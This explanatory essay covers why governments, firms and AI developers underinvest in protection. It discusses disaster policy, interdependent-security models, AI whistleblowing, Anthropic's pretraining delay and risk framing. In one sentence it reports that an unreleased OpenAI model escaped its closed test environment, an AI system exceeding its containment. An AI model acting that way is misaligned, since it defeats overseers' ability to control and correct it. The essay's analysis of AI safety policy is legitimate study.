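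*Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019) argues that politicians had left the experts exposed. Someone has to decide how much risk a town will accept and how much it will pay to reduce the rest. That is a political choice, and politicians tend to avoid it. Mauro Dolce was one of the six acquitted experts, so he has an interest in this argument, but it doesn't depend on his innocence. If nobody has set the level of risk that justifies an evacuation, neither an expert nor a court can judge whether the experts' advice met the standard.

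### Paying now for a benefit that comes later

Politicians have another reason to avoid such decisions, which is that protection costs money now and its benefits come later. Suppose a $2,000 retrofit, such as bolting a house to its foundation, saves an expected $300 a year in earthquake damage. Because money in hand can earn interest, a saving next year is worth less than the same saving today. At an interest rate of 7%, the savings over T years are worth

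$300 × (1 − 1.07^(−T)) / 0.07.

Over ten years, the savings are worth about $2,107, so the retrofit is worth buying. Over three years, they are worth about $787, so an owner who looks only three years ahead will refuse. Interest explains little of the refusal, since three years of savings are worth only $900 even at a zero rate. If the retrofit lasts 30 years, the savings are worth about $3,723, but the same owner will still refuse because he counts only the first three years.

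Meyer and Kunreuther call planning over too short a horizon myopia, but not everyone with a short horizon is making a mistake. Some owners don't have $2,000 and would need a loan to spread the cost. Others expect to move in three years, which is a good reason to refuse only if buyers won't pay extra for a safer house. If the next owner pays $1,617 for the remaining seven years of savings, the seller does as well as someone who stays for all ten.

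An official who builds a levee can't recover the cost from the successor who benefits from it. Unless voters or employers reward protection when the money is spent, the official bears the cost without getting the benefit.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, gained the party no measurable support.

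Government spending was broadly consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

Healy and Malhotra also compared later damage with earlier preparedness spending in the same counties, and estimated that each dollar averted about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. Assuming 4% interest, and that 6% of the protection wears out each year, they put the total savings at about $15. These figures are imprecise. The standard error they report implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average, so the next dollar would save less if the government funds the most useful projects first.

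Despite the paper's title, its tests gave little support to the idea that voters are short-sighted. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term. They also responded about as strongly to relief spending over the three years before an election as to relief spending in the final year alone. These tests are better evidence of how long voters remember spending than of how much they value future safety, so the kind of myopia in the retrofit example could still contribute.

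Healy and Malhotra found a clearer pattern when they separated payments to individuals from spending on shared purposes. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief that paid for things like clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending goes to shared projects, so it would win few votes even if voters thought far ahead.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters want only relief. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred relief. When respondents rated imaginary governors running for re-election, raising spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as raising spending on relief, although respondents knew that either would mean higher taxes and cuts to other programmes.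 A second survey in 2023 also found a strong preference for prevention, so the first result was not just a reaction to the Covid-19 pandemic.

People may favour prevention in a survey and vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballots between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures put only 11 disaster-preparedness measures to voters, who approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures over a similar period. One more defeat would have brought the rate below that average. The results show that voters will pay for protection when asked directly, but not that they prefer it to other spending.

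The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because survey respondents are told that the governor spent money on prevention, whereas few real voters ever hear about a repaired levee or a new drainage channel. Relief arrives while the news is covering the disaster, and some voters get a cheque. A survey by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino also points to a lack of information. It found that people opposed preparedness spending because they didn't know its advantages over relief, not because they lacked experience with disasters (WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021)). When Bechtel and Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

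Legislators make matters worse by misreading their voters. They typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study of state politicians and residents. A politician who believes this has no reason to advertise a flood barrier. Voters who never hear about the barrier can't reward the politician for it, so the next election seems to confirm the belief.

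### Managers who leave before the accident

Managers face a similar problem if accidents are rarer than changes of management. Suppose a plant has a 2% chance of a major accident each year. Someone who manages it for five years has a 90% chance of leaving before one happens. If the manager cuts maintenance and doubles the risk to 4% a year, the chance of leaving in time is still about 82%, and profits look better every year until then. The manager is likely to be promoted and leave a more dangerous plant to the successor.

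The most conservative estimate by TEPCO's researchers was about a 0.21% chance each year of a tsunami that would test or overrun the plant's defences. An executive who served five years therefore had only about a 1% chance of facing one. Holding executives liable after they leave would give them more reason to consider long-term risks. The Tokyo judgment against TEPCO's former executives might have done so if it had been upheld on appeal.

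In other accidents, commercial pressure has sometimes overridden known dangers, though not always because managers expected to leave. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people inside organisations often knew about the hazards behind famous disasters. It blames short-term financial thinking, constant rush and a culture of "no bad news", among other causes. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem on the 737 MAX 8. Boeing told regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and after a series of fatal accidents the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

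The first 737 MAX crash came in 2018, the year after the aircraft entered service, so Boeing's managers could hardly have counted on leaving before an accident. Sales targets and deadlines explain their behaviour better than short tenure does. Case histories cover only companies that had accidents, so they can't show how often managers under the same pressure spend money on safety anyway.

### Speaking out at AI companies

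Caviola's team also surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. The researchers considered two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. They were more worried about criticism for warning of the unlikely one (3.56 against 2.96).

Employees can also lose money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that broad confidentiality agreements stopped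 them from raising concerns.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself deters staff from speaking up, because they can see how hard retaliation would be to prove.

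People at frontier developers now warn in public. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and then the chief executive spoke out soon after Jacob Coxon did, which looks like the cascade Caviola's team would expect after one person goes first. But employees take less risk in saying that AI in general is dangerous than in saying that their company's next model is, because the second claim may reveal confidential information and delay a launch. Outsiders would not know if anyone stayed silent for that reason.

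American law only partly protects such people. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but the risks that worried the letter's signers weren't illegal in 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, includes whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

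New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, and all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). These duties may help whistleblowers indirectly, because if a company hides an incident it must report, an employee who exposes this is reporting a violation of the law. They don't help an employee who thinks a legal launch is too dangerous.

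A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Staff could take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and if the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. Grassley has said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies discourage disclosures, and 22 organisations wrote in support of the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). By early December 2026, three broader bills on frontier AI were also before Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

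Much less is known about how AI executives weigh present costs against later safety. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that frontier developers spend too little on safety research because they must pay for it upfront while rivals share the benefits, and because they are racing for market share. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also suspects that founders in such a young industry are overconfident.

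Short tenure explains delay less well at Anthropic than at a power plant, because Anthropic's chief executive co-founded the company and the warnings concern the next few years. If Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years is right, an executive who plans to stay for the decade faces all of that risk in office. Looking only as far as the next model release could still lead an executive to put off protection, since very little of the risk falls before then.

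## When one party's safety depends on what others do

An executive who judges a risk correctly and expects to run the company for decades may still have a good reason not to pay for protection, because someone else's accident could destroy the company anyway. Economists use the term interdependent security for situations in which one party's protection is worth less when others stay unprotected. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) develops the idea with a model in which an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but not those that other airlines transfer to it. Investigators concluded that the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had started its journey in Malta on another airline, so stricter checks on Pan Am's own passengers would not have caught it.

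### Two firms and one possible loss

In a simple example, two identical firms would each lose L = 1,000 in an accident. An unprotected firm has a probability p = 0.1 of causing its own accident. If its neighbour is unprotected, there is a separate probability q = 0.2 that an accident starts with the neighbour and reaches the firm. Protection costs c and stops every accident that would start with the firm that buys it, but not those that start next door. A firm can suffer the loss only once, even if both accidents happen.

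If the neighbour protects, the firm's only remaining risk is an accident of its own. Without protection it loses pL = 100 on average, so it should protect if c is below 100.

If the neighbour does not protect, a firm that protects pays c and still faces an average loss of qL = 200. A firm that does nothing has a 10% chance of its own accident and, in the other 90% of cases, a 20% chance of the neighbour's:

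pL + (1 − p)qL = 100 + 180 = 280.

Protection is then worth buying only if c + 200 is less than 280, which means c must be below 80. In general the condition is

c < p(1 − q)L.

The limit falls from 100 to 80 because there is a 20% chance that the neighbour's accident destroys the firm anyway and wastes the money. If protection costs 90, each firm's average total cost is as follows.

| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
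|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | 90 | 290 |
| Firm does not | 100 | 280 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. If both protect, each pays 90, and a firm that dropped protection would pay 100. If neither protects, each bears a cost of 280, and a firm that protected alone would raise its own cost to 290 while saving the other 180. Both firms can therefore be stuck with more than three times the necessary cost, although neither has miscalculated.

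A firm that can't see whether its neighbour is protecting itself has to guess. If protection costs 90, the firm should protect itself if it thinks the neighbour is more likely than not to do the same. If protection costs 95, it would need to be at least 75% sure.

Protection is worth less to the firm when it has more unprotected neighbours. If each one independently has a 20% chance of destroying the firm, protection is worth 64 with two such neighbours, about 33 with five and about 11 with ten. Kunreuther and Heal note that in some situations the incentive to protect approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

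### How one firm can tip the rest

If protection costs 90, a regulator who wants both firms to protect needs to subsidise only one of them. A subsidy of slightly more than 10 is enough to persuade the first firm. Protection is then worth 100 to the second firm, because its neighbour is safe, so it buys without a subsidy. The first firm now has a safe neighbour too, and would keep its protection even if the subsidy stopped.

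When firms differ, it matters which one buys protection first. Suppose there are three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and protection costs them 90, 78 and 90. Protection is worth only 64 to a firm with two unprotected neighbours, so none of them buys it. If a subsidy of just over 26 persuades Ash to buy, Birch has only one unprotected neighbour left. Protection is then worth 80 to Birch, more than the 78 it costs, so Birch buys it. Cedar then has no unprotected neighbours and buys it too. Birch would be cheaper to persuade, at just over 14, but Ash and Cedar would not follow, and Birch would give up its protection when the subsidy ended. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, work out the smallest group of firms that can tip all the others into buying protection, and prove that it is also the cheapest such group to subsidise.

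Tipping does not always work. If protection costs 150, both firms would be better off protecting, at 150 each, than going without, at an expected loss of 280 each. But a firm whose neighbour protects would still go without, because its expected loss is then only 100. Persuading one firm to protect therefore does not lead the other to follow. In an earlier version of the paper, Kunreuther and Heal concluded that getting firms to adopt security measures takes regulation, taxes or a coordinating body such as an industry association.

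They also found that computer security and fire protection work like airline security, but vaccination does not. Each person who gets vaccinated makes infection less likely for everyone else, which gives the next person less reason to do so. The first people to get vaccinated therefore can't start a cascade the way Ash does.

These calculations assume that firms know the probabilities and act on them, but people who ignore a 1% risk won't notice that a neighbour has changed it.

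### Herding, charity hazard and harm to outsiders

Other people's choices can affect whether someone seeks protection even when accidents can't spread from one party to another. In herding, people copy others who seem to know something. Kunreuther's team found in the 1970s that homeowners who knew someone with disaster insurance were more likely to have it themselves. Some of this may not have been copying, since neighbours may share an insurance agent or a lender. Either way, one homeowner's policy doesn't protect the house next door from flooding. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, by contrast, an airline responds to whether other airlines actually screen their bags, even if they do so for foolish reasons.

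Charity hazard is the tendency to protect oneself less because one expects aid or a bailout. Evidence on whether disaster aid reduces insurance purchases is mixed. Most of the homeowners whom Kunreuther's team interviewed did not expect federal aid, so expecting aid can't have been their reason for going uninsured. Browne and Hoyt (2000), in *The Demand for Flood Insurance*, found that Americans bought more flood insurance where disaster relief was higher, the reverse of what charity hazard predicts. But relief follows floods, and floods lead more people to buy insurance anyway.

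In *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?*, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) tried to separate the effect of the grants from that of the floods that prompted them. They found that grants to households reduced the average amount of cover by several thousand dollars the following year, but had no detectable effect on how many people bought a policy. In *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding Out of Flood Insurance*, Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues (2013) found a stronger effect in Austria, which has a standing disaster fund, than in Germany, where aid is less certain. Some people seem to buy less cover when they expect aid, especially if they can count on it, but this does not explain well why so many Americans have no flood insurance.

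Firms may also endanger outsiders without paying for the harm. Suppose each of the two firms also does an average of 500 in damage to a nearby town if it goes unprotected. If protection costs each firm 300, both are better off without it even if they coordinate perfectly, because going unprotected costs them only 280 each. Yet protecting both firms would cost 600 and prevent an average of 1,560 in losses, counting the town's. Making the firms pay for the damage would therefore protect the town, but helping them trust each other would not.

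### What changes in a race

For a frontier developer, p is the chance that its own models cause a disaster, and q is the chance that a rival's models cause one that also harms the developer. L is what the developer itself would lose. The cost c includes safety staff, computing power, and the revenue and market position the developer gives up by moving slowly.

If AI killed everyone, it would make no difference whose model did it. Suppose a developer has one rival, and carelessness by either would carry a 0.1 chance of disaster (p = q = 0.1). The developer's caution is worth 100 to it if the rival is careful and 90 if the rival is careless. With four careless rivals, it is still worth about 66. The argument that restraint is pointless because others will go ahead therefore works only if the others are nearly certain to cause the disaster, as at q = 0.95, where caution would be worth just 5.

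A race weakens this conclusion because the cost of caution depends on what rivals do. For the original firms, with q at 0.2, protection might cost 90 if both slow down but 150 for a firm that slows down alone and loses customers to the other. It would still be stable for both firms to protect or for neither to, but a firm should now protect only if it is more than 87.5% sure that its rival will too.

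The problem is worse if overtaking a cautious rival is profitable. A firm that races while the other protects faces an average loss of 100. If it also gains 50 from taking the lead, its net cost is 50, less than the 90 it would pay for protection. Each firm then does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up bearing 280. In this example, any gain above 10 makes mutual protection unstable, and one firm's decision to protect no longer tips the other into protecting. Whether one developer's restraint can spread therefore depends heavily on how much a rival gains by overtaking it.

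In some races, restraint may also increase the danger by letting a more careless company take the lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the illustrative case of a developer that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. To that developer, stopping alone looks like a bad choice. But every developer can believe it is the careful one. Two companies that both reason this way will race each other, and the haste may leave the winner less safe than either expected.

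AI developers also resemble the firms beside the town. An executive would die in a human extinction, but that personal loss is a tiny fraction of the total. In a smaller disaster, a company can lose no more than it owns. Charity hazard could matter for an expensive accident if a developer expects the government to save it from bankruptcy, but nobody could expect compensation for extinction.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

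In late 2026 two developers slowed their AI training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, but Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

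Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

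These are protective investments, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will do little to slow AI. The figures below come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies maintain those periods while AI increasingly automates its own development.

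| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

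Two or three days is about 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress toward dangerous capabilities continues too. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and the longer estimates are medians of wide ranges.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The estimated delay from the proposed 60-day wait is about a third of one year.

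However, the estimate of two to three days measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not what Anthropic's staff achieve in the six weeks. If they make the weights harder to steal and the next model less inclined to break rules, they reduce p for Anthropic's own models even if the world gains almost no time. Outsiders can't yet tell how much they have achieved. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Somebody replied that an employee would probably expose a sham delay announced so publicly.

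### What one company's restraint can achieve

Amodei's case for acting first depends on what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals copy Anthropic because doing so helps them hire, which lowers their c. This differs slightly from how Ash tips Birch, where Ash's caution makes Birch's own caution more valuable. The method should work best for practices that are easy to adopt and that job applicants can see. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of training.

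The response to Amodei's first essay fits this pattern. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, a step Anthropic could take alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that within a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Anthropic was only partly responsible, though. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and Siddiqui (2026) had already reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that he was discussing a voluntary pause with rival labs. Both companies were also reacting to the same break-in at Hugging Face.

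Steps that require companies to give up more have moved more slowly. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety together, and Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Antitrust law therefore obstructs one of the remedies Kunreuther and Heal recommend, an industry body that coordinates its members. Companies also have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method will be hard.

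Critics think Anthropic's example also does harm. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", and argues that the company could set the same example from second place. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

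Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to the industry, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leading company stay ahead. That is a reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely, but this advantage doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own model while others were free to continue.

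Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the steps are far too small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop.

Amodei rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that any one country can make the risks that small alone. They think it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Under their plan, the United States would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show China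 that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

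## Describing the risk differently

Framing a risk differently means changing its description without changing the risk or the price of protection. It costs little and forces nobody to do anything, so it is an attractive remedy to try first. It could help a homeowner who ignores a 1% chance of flooding or looks only one year ahead. It is less likely to slow a developer that races because its rivals are racing, since that developer may already understand the danger perfectly well.

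### The same risk over more years

Flood maps give the chance of a flood in one year, but most owners stay for longer than that. The chance that an event happens at least once over a stated number of years is its cumulative probability. If the chance is p in every year, the chance of escaping for one year is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping for n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The cumulative probability is therefore

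1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 1% annual risk comes to 22% over 25 years, 26% over 30 years (the length of a typical American mortgage) and 39% over 50. (A 2020 primer from the Wharton School gives more than one in four for 25 years, which is slightly too high.) These figures all describe the same risk, but a homeowner whose threshold of concern is 2% would ignore the annual figure and might take the 30-year one seriously.

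Paul Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to car travel in 1978. If each trip carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious injury, a driver who makes 40,000 trips has about a 33% chance of being seriously injured at least once. According to Bradt, the study found that more people wear seat belts when they hear the risk for a lifetime of trips instead of a single trip. Fastening a seat belt costs nothing, though, so this doesn't show that people will pay for protection. In 2006 Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found that people who heard the chance of a flood over 30 years saw more danger than people who heard the chance for one year. The researchers measured how people judged the risk, but not what they did about it.

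Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther tested behaviour in six experiments with laboratory money. In the basic version, players started each of 15 rounds with $95 and could pay 45 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $45. About one player in 100 received real money based on their choices. Some players saw the risk described as 1% per round, and others as 26% over 30 rounds. In an abstract gamble, the 26% figure made players 11.7 percentage points more likely to pay in the first round. When players were instead offered flood insurance for an imaginary house, the increase was 15.2 points, from a baseline of roughly 62%.

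Players learned after every round whether a flood had occurred, so their experience could have gradually outweighed the probability they were told. Some dropped their insurance as rounds passed without a flood, but the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. However, 15 rounds in one sitting are a weak substitute for 15 years, which give a homeowner plenty of time to forget the probability.

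The effect was smaller in an experiment with residents of flood-prone American counties. The 30-year figure raised insurance purchases by only 5.7 percentage points, perhaps because 72% of those who saw the annual figure were already buying. The effect also disappeared in the round after a flood, when many insured players dropped their cover, and returned only several rounds later.

A longer period didn't help much once it exceeded five years. In another of the experiments, each group saw the same 1% annual risk over a different period:

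| Period | Chance that players saw | Increase in first-round purchases over the 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 14.1 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 16.0 points |
| 30 years | 26% | 17.3 points |
| 200 years | 87% | 16.8 points |

The differences between these four groups were small enough to be due to chance. Players may have responded to the larger numbers but discounted them because the periods were longer. The last experiment tested this by varying the number and the period separately, so that a 26% chance could be over ten years or 200. Players did discount some of the larger figures. Compared with a 1% chance, a 63% chance over 200 years raised purchases by 21 points, about half the increase from a 63% chance over ten years. But when the stated chance was below 50%, the period made little difference.

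That last result is a problem because a 26% chance over ten years means about 3% a year, while 26% over 200 years means 0.15%. A communicator can therefore make a remote risk look as urgent as one 20 times larger by choosing a longer period. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that communicators could describe a 0.1% annual risk as an 18% chance over 200 years, which is longer than anyone will own a house. They also tested a fairer version that showed both the annual and the 30-year figure. Players who saw both bought insurance about 3 percentage points more often than players who saw only the annual figure, and about 2 points less often than players who saw only the 30-year one.

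Framing also worked when the insurance was overpriced. In one experiment, insurance against an average loss of 350 units of play money cost some players 350 units and others 1,000. The higher price deterred some people, but the 30-year figure raised purchases by about as much as before. By Bernoulli's formula, a player who had the game's 95,000 units and could lose 35,000 should have paid no more than about 436. The 30-year figure seems to make people more willing to buy protection but no better at judging whether it is worth the price.

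### Adding pictures

Bradt compared the 30-year figure with a more vivid message. In this online survey, 331 people gave the most they would pay to insure the imaginary coastal house described earlier, which had an expected flood loss of $62.50 a month. One group saw the 30-year figure with photographs of flooding, facts about the people and property at risk, and a description of the damage from the 2017 hurricane season. Another group had a short lesson on reading probabilities as frequencies, such as 1 in 100.

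| What respondents saw | Average price they would pay per month | Share willing to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance only | $58.30 | 89% |
| Lesson on frequencies | $49.63 | 81% |
| Annual and 30-year chance | $61.15 | 89% |
| Both figures with vivid detail | $71.46 | 99% |

The 30-year figure alone added less than $3, which could easily be chance. The vivid version added $13, or a statistically significant $12.50 after Bradt adjusted for differences between respondents. The survey was too small to show that the pictures had any effect beyond that of the 30-year figure, because the $10 gap between those two groups could also be chance. The lesson in statistics seems to have backfired, perhaps by making clear how small a 1-in-100 risk is.

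Respondents stated these prices but did not have to pay them. They also answered on a slider from $0 to $125, and its midpoint happened to equal the expected loss. People who left the slider near the middle would look as if they had calculated carefully.

The vivid message may have improved people's judgement. Their average offer of $71.46 a month is almost exactly what Bernoulli's formula recommends for an owner with $300,000 ($862 a year, or about $72 a month). But the photographs count as informative only if people who saw them would offer less for protection against a flood 100 times less likely. Bradt's survey can't show whether they would, because every group considered the same 1% flood.

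Other researchers found no average benefit from either numbers or visual aids. In *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021) gave homeowners cumulative probabilities in an online experiment, with or without pictures that showed the risk on a ladder or a grid. Demand for insurance generally rose among younger homeowners and those more concerned about climate change, and fell among older and less concerned ones. Older people may have expected to leave the house well before the end of a long period. A message that works on young survey volunteers could discourage older people, who own most of the houses, from buying insurance.

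### Telling people what others do

Since people often copy their neighbours, a message about other people's precautions might persuade them to take their own. Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *All by myself?* with 1,200 Dutch and 605 Spanish homeowners. Participants imagined owning a house for 25 years with a 1% annual chance of a flood, and decided once how much play money to invest in floodproofing. One participant would receive up to €650, depending on their choices and luck.

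Some participants read that 70% of people in earlier research had chosen to invest. Others saw what share had chosen each amount, or guessed what other people would do before deciding. None of this made a measurable difference. The gaps between groups ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of 0.23.

The messages should have been news to most participants. About 75% invested, but on average they guessed that only 46% would. Those who gave higher guesses invested more, which could be herding, or they may just have assumed that other people thought as they did.

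Mol and colleagues wondered whether the cost of investing had put people off, so they also offered the Spanish homeowners a link to free advice on flood protection. They told half of them that 68% of homeowners had already installed at least one protective measure. Only 63 of the 605 clicked the link, and the message made no difference to the number of clicks either.

Nobody in these flood experiments bought a real policy or floodproofed a real house. Chaudhry's and Mol's participants played for money that few of them would receive, and Bradt's participants only stated a price. Printing the 30-year figure on every flood map would cost little, but the evidence doesn't show how many more owners would buy insurance as a result.

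### Warnings about AI

Researchers have also tested messages about AI, so far mostly by measuring opinions. Critics, including Ball, often object that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

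The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. The closest any result came to showing that the headlines distracted readers from present harms was in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. Every group in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

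The experiments show that individuals can worry about both kinds of harm. A regulator with a fixed budget may still have to choose between them, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that warnings could distract if they are very abstract, concern only systems that don't yet exist and explicitly play down current harms. This is a reason to word warnings carefully, but only a weak reason to withhold them.

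Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously think campaigners should talk about something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children, and hope public pressure over these will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks.

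The paper's main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages, drawn at random from a set of 18, and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, messages about children came second, and messages about existential risk did worst. The abstract says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

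This ranking shows which message people prefer, but not whether any of them works. The six themes would still be ranked from first to last if all of them persuaded people to act, or if none did. The survey had no comparison group that saw no message, and it did not measure whether people signed petitions or sent letters. In separate focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with political action. The researchers set out to mobilise the public, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI.

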